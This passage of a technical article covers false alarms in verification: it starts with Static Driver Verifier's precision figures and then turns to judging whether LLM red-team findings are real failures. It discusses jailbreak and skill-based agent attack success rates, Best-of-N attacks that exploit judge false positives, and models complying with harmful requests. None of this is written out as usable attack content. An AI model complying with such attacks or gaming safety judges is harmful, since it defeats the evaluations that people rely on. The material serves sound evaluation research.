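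The same approach has spread to specifications that compare two runs of a network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a verifier that, after a spurious counterexample, treats positive and negative differences between a neuron's values in the two runs as separate cases.

### False alarms that refinement cannot remove

A false alarm caused by a wrong specification, or by a wrong description of the concrete system, passes the check, so the loop stops and reports a failure. A finer abstraction would not help, because it would still have to include the same behaviour.

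Driver bugs caused 85% of the crashes in Windows XP, according to *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006), and many of these bugs came from the complicated rules for calling the operating system. Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier uses CEGAR to check whether drivers follow these rules. A mistake in its CEGAR engine, its version of the rules or its environment model can cause a false alarm. The environment model is ordinary C code that calls the driver and stands in for the operating system's routines.

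Ball and colleagues report in their paper on SLAM2, the tool's second engine, that the share of false alarms fell from 25.7% to under 4% for drivers written for WDM, an older Windows driver interface. They count as false alarms both mistaken reports and checks in which the tool ran out of time or memory or gave up. The 25.7% appears to be the sum of the 19.7% of reported defects that were false and the 6% of all checks that gave no useful result. These percentages have different denominators, so their sum is not a share of either the reported defects or the checks.

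The results are clearer when we look only at the mistaken reports. The table also includes drivers for KMDF, a newer interface that handles more of the common work for the driver.

| Drivers | Tool release | Engine | Defects reported | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDM | 1.6 | SLAM1 | 157 | 31 | 80.3% |
| WDM | 2.0 | SLAM1 | 564 | 51 | 91.0% |
| WDM | 2.0 | SLAM2 | 512 | 2 | 99.6% |
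| KMDF | 1.6 | SLAM1 | 300 | 75 | 75% |
| KMDF | 2.0 | SLAM1 | 271 | 0 | 100% |
| KMDF | 2.0 | SLAM2 | 271 | 0 | 100% |

For KMDF drivers, all 75 false reports disappeared between the two releases while the engine stayed the same. Ball and colleagues attribute this mainly to improvements in the environment model and the rules. Refinement therefore could not have removed most of these false alarms, because people had to find and correct the mistakes in the model or the rules.

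The WDM figures are harder to interpret. Precision rose between the releases with the old engine, but Microsoft had also increased the number of rules from 68 to 83. False reports rose from 31 to 51, and precision improved because the number of real defects rose much faster. Some of that improvement may have come from new rules that were easy to check.

### What the new engine changed

Replacing SLAM1 with SLAM2 in the same release cut the false WDM reports from 51 to 2, while the number of real defects hardly changed (513 and 510). One of the new engine's several improvements was to translate a sequence of statements into the abstraction together instead of one at a time. Suppose a program sets x to 1 and then adds 1, and the abstraction tracks only whether x is 2. After the first statement, the abstraction records only that x is not 2, which is not enough to determine whether x is 2 after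 the second. If the tool translates both statements together, it can determine that x is 2.

SLAM2 also searches for contradictions from both ends of a path. SLAM1 worked forward from the start and stopped at the first contradiction it found. If that contradiction gave it no new facts, it tried to correct the abstraction's transitions and gave up if that failed. SLAM2 keeps looking for other contradictions in the same path, which may supply new facts.

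But most of the 49 false reports that disappeared did not become proofs that the driver was correct; Ball and colleagues list only 5 that did. In 36 cases the new engine ran out of time or memory, and in 11 it gave up. (These add up to 52, slightly more than the 49 implied by the totals.) Developers no longer have to investigate these mistaken reports, but in the cases without a proof, the tool has not determined whether the driver obeys the rule. The share of all WDM checks without a useful result rose from 2.1% to 3.3%.

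Part of that increase may come from a fault in the old engine. When SLAM1 corrected the abstraction's transitions, it sometimes removed steps that the real program could take. With those steps missing, the checker can declare a faulty program correct, which Ball and colleagues call false verification. In 64 checks, SLAM1 had declared the driver correct but SLAM2 ran out of resources. Ball and colleagues report strong evidence that SLAM1's proofs in these checks relied on this error, though they did not examine each case.

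They found such faults by running different engines on the same drivers. They also compared SLAM2 with Yogi, another Microsoft engine. On WDM drivers, 18 of Yogi's 523 reports were false, against 2 of 520 for SLAM2. SLAM2 found 18 real defects that Yogi missed, and Yogi found 2 that SLAM2 missed. Such a comparison can expose a mistake in one engine, but if both use the same environment model, they can report the same false alarm.

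The choice of test drivers also makes the precision figures difficult to apply elsewhere. A presentation by Ball and colleagues gives the false-alarm rate as less than 4% "on real drivers", but according to the SLAM2 paper, the tests combined drivers that ship with Windows, sample drivers and drivers in which testers had deliberately planted defects. The planted defects increase the number of true reports and so raise precision. On a collection of mostly correct drivers, the same tool could produce as many false alarms and have much lower precision.

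The results were good enough for Microsoft to require its own drivers to pass the tool before shipping them with Windows 7. Extending the tool took a lot of work because each new class of drivers needed its own environment model, and Lahiri and colleagues report that it also performed poorly on rules about memory corruption. Microsoft's *Using Static Driver Verifier to Find Defects in Windows Drivers* says that the company no longer supports the tool and left it out of the driver kit for Windows 24H2.

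Correcting an environment model can hide real bugs. If an engineer removes an error code that a system call never seems to return, the false alarms it caused disappear. But if the real call does return it, even rarely, the tool will no longer check those runs and may pass a driver that crashes when the error occurs. Refinement, when done correctly, avoids this problem because splitting groups keeps all the behaviour of the concrete system. An engineer who edits the model has no such guarantee and needs to know how the operating system really behaves.

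## Deciding whether a red-team finding is a real failure

A red-team finding normally comes from the model itself, so a reviewer can skip the question that SplitPATH answers, which is whether the system can behave this way at all. To decide whether the response was a failure, the reviewer has four other questions to ask:

1. Does the behaviour recur when someone runs the prompt again?
2. Did the model do what the request asked?
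3. Could the output cause the harm that the finding names?
4. Was the request harmful at all?

The questions are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to answer. Anyone can rerun a prompt, and most readers can tell a refusal from an answer. Only someone who knows chemistry can judge whether a chemical procedure would work, and the team needs a policy to decide whether a model should refuse to discuss it. A team with a fixed set of test requests can settle the last question in advance, once for each request instead of once for each finding.

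A finding that fails any of the last three questions is a false positive, but the mistakes differ. If the model did not do what the request asked, the judge has usually misread a refusal as compliance. If the model answered but the answer could not hurt anyone, the finding is a harmless answer to a harmful-sounding request, like the joke headline about the pizza-powered Tesla. If there was no reason to refuse the request, the finding is a proper answer to a benign one. For example, when a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, a classifier might flag the correct reply because it mentions toxic gas. Developers need to tell these mistakes apart because training a model on each would teach it something different.

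Failing the first question does not make a finding false. A harmful response that never appears again was still harmful when it appeared.

### Running the prompt again

Language models usually pick each word at random from a set of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful response in 5% of runs. A reviewer who tries it once more has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05). A clean rerun therefore suggests that the failure is less common than it appeared, but does not refute the finding. A 5% failure rate is serious if many thousands of people send similar prompts.

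An attack that succeeds once can fail often when it is rerun. *Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) collected 206 attacks on AI agents that load "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular tasks. Each attack was included only if an AI agent acting as a judge read the log of the run and confirmed that the attack had worked. The researchers later ran two held-out groups of these attacks ten times against an undefended agent. On average, 48% of the attacks in one group and 61% in the other succeeded.

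Judge error explains part of the drop. In a manual check of the collection, 12% of the judge's confirmed successes were false. Even if those attacks never worked, they would lower the rate only to 88%. Selection probably accounts for much of the rest. An attack that works only half the time can still pass a single trial, and it then enters the record as one success in one attempt. The later runs may also have used a different model from the one the attack first worked on.

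Testers can require more than one success before they report a finding. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of commercial models for the research organisation FAR.AI, which counted a method of attack only if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one area of risk. Each method first had to work on half of 8 requests and then on half of 24 new ones, so a single lucky response was not enough. This procedure tests whether a failure extends to other requests, which is stricter than repeating it on the same one.

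Replaying a counterexample in CEGAR shows whether the path is a real violation of the specification or spurious, but rerunning a prompt doesn't show whether a red-team finding is a real failure. The first response still happened even if the second one differs, and if the two are identical, the reviewer has the same text to judge and no formal specification to judge it against.

### Eight judges on the same responses

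Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 5 developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the judge model, and 23 gave none. The judges' instructions ranged from a one-line request for a harm score between 1 and 5 to a rubric with many rules.

To find out how much the choice of judge matters, Wan and colleagues had eight judges score the same 2,080 responses. They collected the responses by putting 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, the test set that the reviewed papers reused most often, to Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tried each request on each model with two attack methods, one that rarely worked and one that usually did.

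The first author labelled the 1,040 responses from the attack that rarely worked, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and counted 48 as real failures of the models. The table compares each judge with these labels. The last two columns give the attack success rate a researcher would have reported using each judge.

| Judge | Real failures missed (of 48) | False positives added | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
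|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | – | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Refusal list | 7 | 27 | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 10 | 12 | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 7 | 24 | 6.3% | 6.2% |
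| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 9 | 8 | 4.4% | 4.6% |

A judge can get the overall rate right and still be wrong about many individual findings. GPT-4o, given a scale but no criteria, counted 48 failures, exactly as many as the human labeller, but 16 of them were false and it missed 16 real ones. These errors cancel out in a published success rate, but they still matter to a developer who plans to correct the model finding by finding.

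All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They split on the other 112, which contain 39 of the 48 real failures. Llama Guard 3 missed three failures in total, so the 918 unanimous rejections can contain at most three. A team with several judges could therefore have people read only the disputed responses, about a ninth of the total, and find most of the errors.

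The refusal list is a crude rule that can produce errors in both directions. It has 37 phrases, including "I cannot", "I'm sorry", "never" and "is not", and a response that contains none of them counts as a model failure. The refusal "I won't help with that" contains none of the phrases, so it would count as a failure. A harmful answer that includes the word "never" would pass as a refusal.

OpenAI Moderation, which scores responses without their requests, had the most false positives, many of them refusals. It flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the human labeller had not counted as failures. According to the refusal list, 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation also has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 failures it missed were answers to requests for false or misleading content.

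### A ranking that reversed

The choice of judge also affected which model looked safer. By the human labels, the attack succeeded at similar rates on both models (4.2% of the requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of those to Llama-3). Using OpenAI Moderation as the judge made Llama-3 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama-2 (7.7% against 3.5%), while using the HarmBench classifier reversed the order (1.9% for Llama-3 against 4.4% for Llama-2).

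The difference under OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the one under the HarmBench classifier did not, so it could be due to chance. The other six judges put the two models within one percentage point of each other. Most researchers would therefore have chosen a judge that led them to the same conclusion as the human labeller.

Still, both gaps have identifiable causes. The misread refusals raised Llama-3's rate under OpenAI Moderation. Its rate under the HarmBench classifier was lower because the classifier missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 real failures, 14 of which were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews.

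Larger differences remained when the judge changed. The second attack method worked far better than the first under all eight judges, though the measured gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

A researcher can change the result by moving the cutoff, even with the same judge and scores. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for harm. When Wan and colleagues counted every score of 3 or more as a failure, the success rate was 4.6%. When they counted only a score of 5, as some earlier researchers had done, it fell to 1.3%. In another version, which used a scale from 0 to 10, moving the cutoff hardly changed the success rate because most scores lay at one end or the other.

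The first author wrote the labelling rule after a pilot round and applied it alone, so the human labels are one person's judgement, and Wan and colleagues call them a reference point rather than the truth. The two models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and all the requests were in English and came from one test set. The researchers also left the list of hazard categories out of the prompt for Llama Guard 3, which may have affected its results. The exact error counts probably would not carry over to current models, but the reasons for the errors, such as scoring a response without its request or having no category for a type of harm, do not depend on the age of the model.

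### Doing what was asked and doing harm

Wan and colleagues separate whether the model followed the instruction from whether the result could hurt anyone, two questions that judges often mix together. The refusal list checks only whether the model refused. The HarmBench classifier checks whether the response is an unambiguous example of the requested behaviour, and Llama Guard 3 checks whether the text is unsafe. The three can give different results for the same response even when all of them work correctly.

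In one response in the study, the model agreed to give instructions for a bomb and then gave a recipe for sauce. The human labeller did not count this as a failure, because the model had not given the instructions. A judge that considered only the opening words would have counted it as one.

In another case, Llama-3 was asked for fake news and wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. The story roughly met the request, but nobody would believe it. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the GPT-4o judges treated it as parody.

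The labelling rule depended on how serious the request was. For weapons, hacking and similar requests, a response counted as a failure if the model agreed and gave steps toward the goal, even if the steps would not work. For fake news, insults and other less serious requests, a response counted only if its content could cause harm, so obvious jokes and clearly labelled fiction did not count.

This rule is open to dispute. If instructions for a weapon would not work, they cannot cause the harm named in the finding, so a stricter reviewer could call the finding a false positive. But the model still complied with the request, and a more capable model that also complied might give instructions that do work. Most reviewers also have no safe way to test such instructions. A developer has reason to prefer the stricter rule when measuring how dangerous the present model is, and the looser rule when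 testing whether its refusals hold.

Timm and colleagues also counted willingness and detail instead of proven usefulness. For technical requests, their labellers required methods, quantities or named compounds specific enough for an expert to check, but did not require these details to be correct. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure accuracy or how much the responses would help an attacker. They cite recent evidence that more capable models lose less of their ability under attack, which makes useless answers less likely but does not rule them out.

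Reviewers also need enough knowledge to apply a rule consistently. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator with programming experience can judge whether code would work but may be unable to tell whether a claim about the history of an unfamiliar country is false. That annotator might accept an invented claim as true and miss a real failure.

A reviewer who stops at the first "no" to the four questions can also dismiss a real failure. Timm and colleagues gave their labellers an example in which an attacker asks for one kind of harmful program and the model supplies a different one. They told the labellers not to count this, because the response does not serve the attacker's goal. That is reasonable for measuring whether an attack achieved its purpose, but the model still produced a working harmful program, so a developer should not dismiss the finding as a false positive. When the model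 does something other than what was requested, the reviewer still has to check whether what it did was acceptable.

### Judges that miss failures and judges that invent them

The eight judges in the study by Wan and colleagues erred in both directions, and two recent audits point in opposite directions. Timm and colleagues found that their judge missed far more failures than it invented. It scored each response in three ways, each time with GPT-5.4-mini:

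- how far the response complied with the harmful request
- whether it addressed that request or drifted to something else
- how much it contained of a prepared list of harmful details

The judge counted a response as a failure only if all three scores passed a threshold. Such a judge should rarely flag a harmless response, but it will miss a real failure that falls just short on one score.

Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses to check the judge. They took 400 from two models on which attacks often worked, chosen so that the judge had counted about half as failures, and 200 at random from two models on which attacks rarely worked. The labellers found 260 failures. The judge had missed 74 of them and had wrongly flagged 10 of the other 340 responses.

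The team then reviewed all 84 disagreements again. The reviewers saw only the request and the response, not the decisions of the judge or the first labeller. They agreed with the judge in 18 cases, so more than a fifth of the judge's apparent errors were human errors. Of these, 16 were supposed misses that were not failures, and 2 were supposed false positives that were real failures.

| | Before blind review | After blind review |
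|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 260 | 246 |
| Failures that the judge missed | 74 | 58 |
| Acceptable responses | 340 | 354 |
| False positives | 10 | 8 |

The effect was largest for GPT-5.5, one of the two models that rarely failed. The first labellers had found five failures among its 100 responses, and the judge had missed all five. On the second reading, none of the five was a failure. The judge had flagged two other GPT-5.5 responses, and both remained false positives, so every reported failure of this model in the sample was wrong.

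The blind review probably makes the judge look somewhat better than it was, because it covered only the disagreements and so missed any mistakes that the judge and the labeller shared. A second person had independently labelled a fifth of the sample, and the two labellers generally agreed. But they followed the same instructions, so their agreement does not show that the instructions define a failure correctly.

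In their audit, Yang and colleagues checked two judges, one that had selected attacks for the collection and one that scored the final experiments. For each judge, they drew equal numbers of attacks that it had called successful and unsuccessful, and compared the logs with a description of what each attack was supposed to achieve. Of the attacks called successful, 12% were false positives for the first judge and 4% for the second. Neither judge missed a success in the sample, though Yang and colleagues warn that this does not mean the judges never would.

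After the blind review, about 4% of the failures reported by the FAR.AI judge were false, the same share as for the second judge in *Defense-as-Skill*, so the two audits differ less on false positives than they first appear to. They differ mainly in missed failures, because the FAR.AI judge missed nearly a quarter of the real ones.

The tasks may explain this. The judges in *Defense-as-Skill* had a description of the exact action to look for in a log, such as sending a file to the wrong place. A judge with such a description is unlikely to overlook the action, but it may mistake an attempt for a completed action. In every error that Yang and colleagues found, the judge reported a success although the log did not show the required effect. The FAR.AI judge had to decide whether a text contained enough harmful detail. It compared the text with a list drawn from another model's answers, so it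 could give a harmful response with different details too low a score.

A team therefore has to measure, for each judge and task, whether the judge overstates or understates failures. Reviewing only the reported failures will uncover the false positives but not the missed failures, such as the 58 that the FAR.AI judge did not report.

### When people disagree about the request

All 520 requests in the study by Wan and colleagues were harmful by design, so none of the false positives could be a proper answer to a benign request. The study therefore leaves the fourth question to whoever wrote the test set.

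Before testing, Timm and colleagues tried to settle what would count as a real failure. They wrote 180 technical requests meant to be harmful because of the information requested, not because of any stated intention. As an example of what to avoid, they give a request for a gun to shoot people at a public event. Without the stated purpose, this becomes a question about how to get a gun, which many people ask for lawful reasons. Two experts rated whether each request made technical sense, was harmful beyond ordinary professional use, and could be reworded to sound innocent.

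The experts largely agreed about biology, nuclear and radiological material, and computer security, but were more divided on chemistry and explosives. Some pointed out that a chemistry or explosives request with no stated purpose could have a legitimate one. Industry and teaching use many of the same materials and procedures. If experts cannot agree whether a request is harmful, a judge's verdict on the answer depends on which expert's view its instructions follow.

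To keep these doubts from affecting their results, the researchers added 180 requests with openly harmful purposes. Half of each area's 72 test requests came from this set and half from the technical requests. An attack method had to work on 54 of the 72 to pass, so one that worked on all 36 technical requests would still have needed to work on 18 of the openly harmful ones. A few doubtful requests could therefore hardly change the number of methods that passed.

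This protects the count of successful methods, but not the individual findings. A developer who corrects the model using every flagged response will also be using answers to the disputed chemistry questions. Each of those answers may be a real failure or a proper response to a legitimate question, and rereading it will not settle which.

Timm and colleagues also asked the tested models whether the requests were harmful. In the disputed areas, almost every model said that almost every request was, and the models refused the requests when no attack was used. This is weak evidence that the requests were harmful, because a model that refuses too much would also describe harmless requests as harmful. The judge's false-positive rate was highest in chemistry, at 7.6%, and chemistry accounted for 5 of the 8 false positives that remained after review across the five areas. These numbers are too small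 to show that disputes about the requests caused the errors.

### Judges on benign questions

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, a study outside red-teaming, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested how well language models find factual errors in answers to ordinary questions based on supplied documents. For each of 300 questions, they changed one fact in the documents, for example replacing a 48% rise in attendance at basketball games with a 35% rise. Three language models answered from the altered documents, and the same three then judged every answer against the original documents without knowing what had changed.

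Another model recorded whether each answer had adopted the planted error. If a judge flagged an answer that had not adopted it, the flag looked like a false positive. The verdicts on the 275 questions whose alterations had passed all the checks included 209 such flags.

One of the researchers reviewed 25 of the apparent false positives and confirmed none of them. In 22 cases the judge had found a different error in the answer, 2 cases had an incorrect record of whether the answer had adopted the planted error, and 1 was unclear. In one example, the judge correctly flagged an answer to a question about how changes at the US Securities and Exchange Commission had affected the reporting of leases. The answer avoided the planted error but credited the commission with the effects of an accounting rule that another body had issued.

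The judges had been looking for any error, while the reference label recorded only one. The same problem can arise in red-teaming when a label records whether the model carried out a particular request and the judge looks for anything harmful in the response. The label and the judge can then disagree even when both are correct, so someone has to read the response to find out whether either was wrong.

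The study also includes 14 answers that should not have been flagged, because the model ignored the altered documents and gave the original, correct fact. The three judges gave 42 verdicts on these answers and flagged none of them.

These results are encouraging but cover a narrow case. There were no false positives in the 25 reviewed cases, but the true share among such cases could still be as high as about 12%. Selvam and Ghosh also chose the cases to understand why disagreements occurred, not to estimate how common each cause was. More importantly, their judges could check each answer against the documents, whereas a red-team judge has no document to consult when deciding whether a question about household chemicals should be answered.

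### Findings that a computer can test

Software vulnerabilities are easier to check because a tester can often run the attack and observe its effect. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a tool developed at the company Knostic that uses language models to search code for security flaws. Korda and Evron tried it on eight open-source projects, including WordPress and OpenSSL.

The tool first flagged 376 pieces of code as potentially vulnerable. A language model then acted as an outside attacker with no special access and looked for a way to exploit each one. It kept 190 and dropped the rest, for example because a login or an input check blocked the attack. For each of the 190, another model wrote a test and an environment to run it in. The tool then ran the test in an isolated container.

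| Result of running the test | Findings |
|---|---|
| Attack reproduced | 144 |
| Inconclusive | 24 |
| Not reproduced | 13 |
| Test failed to run properly | 8 |
| Blocked | 1 |

Korda and Evron call the 190 findings "confirmed", but at that stage only a model's reasoning supported them. The 144 that the tool reproduced have stronger evidence. The other 46 can't all be counted as false alarms, because in 32 cases the test was inconclusive or did not run properly. Those 32 findings remain undecided, as a counterexample does when a solver times out.

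The tool never ran tests for the 186 findings it dropped. Some of them may have been real vulnerabilities for which the model found no exploit. The drop from 376 to 190 therefore measures how many findings the model rejected, not how many were false. The share of findings the model kept varied widely between projects. It kept 85 of 129 in Flowise, a platform for building AI applications, but only 3 of 28 in OpenSSL.

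A tester can often learn more by running an attack than by rerunning a prompt, because the harm is often a visible effect on a computer. If the test reads a file that should be off limits, the tester does not have to judge how dangerous a paragraph sounds. But if the model builds a test environment without a protection that the real application has, the attack may succeed there and fail in practice. Static Driver Verifier has the same weakness when its model of Windows allows something that the real system does not.

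People also have to decide which effects count as harm. Korda and Evron told their tool to ignore attacks that affect only the attacker's own data. That rule removes many pointless reports, but running the test cannot show whether the rule defines a vulnerability correctly.

Findings about AI agents are generally harder to confirm than software vulnerabilities but easier to confirm than findings about chat responses. If an agent deletes a file or sends a password to a stranger, a program can often check the file or the network record directly. It cannot determine whether the user authorised the action unless someone has recorded that. Most chat responses have no such effect to check, because any harm depends on what a reader later does with the text.

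## Estimating how many reported failures are false

A red-team run can produce thousands of findings, and few teams can review them all by hand. A team can estimate what share of the findings are false if it has measured how often its judge errs and knows how often the attacks really work. The attacks' success rate matters because even an accurate judge produces mostly false reports when real failures are rare enough.

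### The three rates behind precision

Precision, the share of reported failures that are real, depends on three rates:

- the share of attempts that are real failures (π)
- the share of real failures that the judge flags (η)
- the share of acceptable responses that the judge flags (φ)

Out of N attempts, the judge flags πηN real failures and (1 − π)φN acceptable responses. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

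precision = πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

*Agentic Security* applies this formula to a simple judge that looks for signs of compliance, such as an affirmative opening or the first line of a numbered list. For illustration, the paper assumes that 5% of attempts are real failures and that the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 30% of the rest. Out of 1,000 attempts, the judge would flag 45 of the 50 real failures and 285 of the 950 acceptable responses. Only 45 of its 330 reports would be real, a precision of 14%.

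Catching more failures would barely raise this judge's precision, which would reach only 15% even if the judge caught all 50. Halving the share of acceptable responses that it flags would raise precision to 24%, because acceptable responses outnumber real failures by 19 to 1.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before the judge evaluates an attempt, the odds that it is a real failure are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A flag multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio η/φ, which is 3 for this judge. The odds become 3 to 19, the same as 45 to 285.

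### Precision from measured error counts

The eight-judge comparison by Wan and colleagues allows the same calculation with real judges. Human labelers judged 4.6% of the responses to be real failures, close to the 5% in the illustration. The table gives the precision of five of the judges, calculated from their error counts.

| Judge | Reports | Real | Precision | Acceptable responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
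| Refusal list | 68 | 41 | 60% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 45 | 69% | 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 27 | 82% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 13 | 22% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 47 | 39 | 83% | 0.8% |

The refusal list wrongly flagged 27 of the 992 acceptable responses. That is an error rate of under 3%, but four in ten of its reports were false because acceptable responses far outnumbered the 48 real failures.

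All five judges did better than the one in the illustration. Even the refusal list flagged only 2.7% of acceptable responses, compared with the assumed 30%, because the two Llama models used the list's phrases in most of their responses. A team therefore shouldn't use an error rate measured for another judge or another set of responses.

Precision also changes when the same judge is used on a safer model. Blind review showed that the judge Timm and colleagues used had caught 76% of the real failures and flagged 2.3% of the acceptable responses. About 96% of the failures it reported in the audit were real, but the sample was deliberately chosen to include many flagged responses. The next table applies the same error rates to 1,000 attempts on models with different failure rates.

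| Attempts that are real failures | Real reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 382 | 11 | 97% |
| 10% | 76 | 20 | 79% |
| 5% | 38 | 21 | 64% |
| 1% | 8 | 22 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 23 | 3% |

As a model improves, reports of real failures disappear while false reports continue. Once the model is fairly safe, a developer who corrects it after every report will therefore be responding mostly to false positives.

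The lower rows are rough estimates. The 2.3% false positive rate comes from only 8 false positives, and Timm and colleagues give a 95% interval of 1.1% to 4.4%. That range alone would put precision in the 1% row between 15% and 41%. The table also assumes that the judge errs equally often on every model, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges' accuracy varies with the model, the attack and the subject of the request.

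A judging method can have high accuracy but low precision. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six methods on 330 responses, none of them outright refusals. Human labellers had marked 73 of the responses as successful attacks. The JailbreakBench method, in which a language model gives one overall verdict, agreed with the labels 85.5% of the time, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench method's precision was only 64.7%, meaning that 30 of the 85 successes it reported were false.

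On the same responses, JADES had an accuracy of 95.2%, and Mu's figures imply that 10 of its 77 reports were false. JADES breaks the harmful request into smaller questions, weights them by importance and scores how well the response answers each one. Both methods used the same language model, so the improvement came from the procedure.

### Correcting an attack success rate

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects published attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In the illustration with 330 reports, this lowers the reported rate from 33% to 4.5%. The corrected rate excludes false positives but also leaves out the real failures that the judge missed. Dividing it by 0.9, the share of real failures the judge catches, gives the true rate of 5%.

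A team can also work back to the true rate from the judge's error rates, without knowing its precision. If R is the share of attempts that the judge flags, then R = πη + (1 − π)φ, and solving for π gives:

π = (R − φ) / (η − φ)

With R at 0.33, the estimate is 0.03 / 0.6, or 5%. But it is very sensitive to φ when real failures are rare. If the judge flags 32% of acceptable responses instead of 30%, the estimate falls to 1.7%. A team would have to label thousands of responses to tell those two values of φ apart reliably, so it cannot measure rare failures well with such a noisy judge.

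False positives also accumulate when an attack tries the same request many times. Best-of-N sends many slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. Suppose the model never produces anything harmful and the judge flags 2.3% of acceptable responses. After 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one false positive, which would make the attack appear to have worked, is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* allowed Best-of-N up to 10,000 tries per request and found that it exploits false positives more than other attacks do.

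### Adding a second judge

A team can pass every flagged response to a second judge and keep only those that both judges flag. *Agentic Security* assumes a second judge that catches 85% of real failures and flags 10% of acceptable responses. Among the 330 reports, this keeps about 38 of the 45 real failures and about 29 of the 285 false positives. Precision rises from 14% to 57%, and reviewers read 67 reports instead of 330.

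The second judge also discards about seven of the 45 real failures. The first judge had already missed five, so together they lose about 12 of the original 50. Reviewers who read only the remaining reports will not see these failures.

The calculation assumes that the judges err independently, so an acceptable response that the first judge wrongly flags is no more likely than any other acceptable response to be wrongly flagged by the second. Two judges that both react to the word "bomb" violate this assumption, because both will flag a refusal that mentions one. *Agentic Security* represents this dependence with a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the second judge behaves like the first. In the table below, this number is the share of flagged responses on which the second judge copies the first judge's verdict.

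| Verdicts repeated | Real failures kept | False positives kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 29 | 57% |
| 20% | 40 | 80 | 33% |
| 50% | 42 | 157 | 21% |
| All | 45 | 285 | 14% |

Repeating one verdict in five removes more than half of the gain. If the second judge repeats every verdict, it adds nothing except cost.

Some evidence suggests that red-team judges share errors. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, at least one of the 10 responses that all eight judges flagged was acceptable, because the unanimous verdicts covered only 9 real failures. If the judges' errors were independent and occurred at the measured rates, the chance of all eight wrongly flagging even one of the 992 acceptable responses would be less than one in a billion. However, the single human labeller may have been wrong about that response.

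*A Coin Flip for Safety* comes closer to testing a second judge directly. Its human labellers read only responses that one judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The researchers then ran four other judges on a selection of these responses, half of which the labellers had considered harmful. They describe the judges as performing, on average, only slightly better than a coin flip. A judge with exactly 50% accuracy on such a selection flags acceptable responses as often as harmful ones, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it cannot improve the first judge's precision.

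### Choosing judges that make different mistakes

*Agentic Security* recommends adding a second judge from a different provider, a judge that looks at a different kind of evidence, or a rule that checks something the first model cannot fake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, which supports changing provider. But it also found that accurate models share more errors with each other than weak ones do, which can undo the benefit of switching between leading providers.

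*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation between judges' errors on a task of choosing the better of two responses. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. Leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42 on one dataset, and three Gemini models had 0.40. Pairs of a leading model and a small open-weight model had 0.07. However, the small models were much less accurate, and a mixed panel of eleven judges did slightly worse by majority vote (91.5%) than GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone (93.3%).

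Larger panels help less than their size suggests when judges make correlated errors. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they provide roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. The main panel of Hossain and colleagues had ten small-model judges, made from five models with two prompts each. Their error correlation was 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. On that dataset, judges with the same style of prompt shared no more errors than judges with different styles.

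*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them, taking the majority view of 100 people as correct.

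Neither study used red-team verdicts, so these correlations may not hold for them. A team can instead have people label a sample of the responses that both judges flagged, and so estimate the pair's precision directly, without assuming that the judges err independently.

### Attempts that no judge can score

A judge may be unable to assess an attempt because the call ended in an error, a filter cut off the response, or the output is in a format the judge cannot read. A language model acting as the judge may also refuse to process harmful text, and Mu used an "uncensored" model to reduce such refusals. *Agentic Security* reports that most red-teaming tools record such attempts as unsuccessful attacks.

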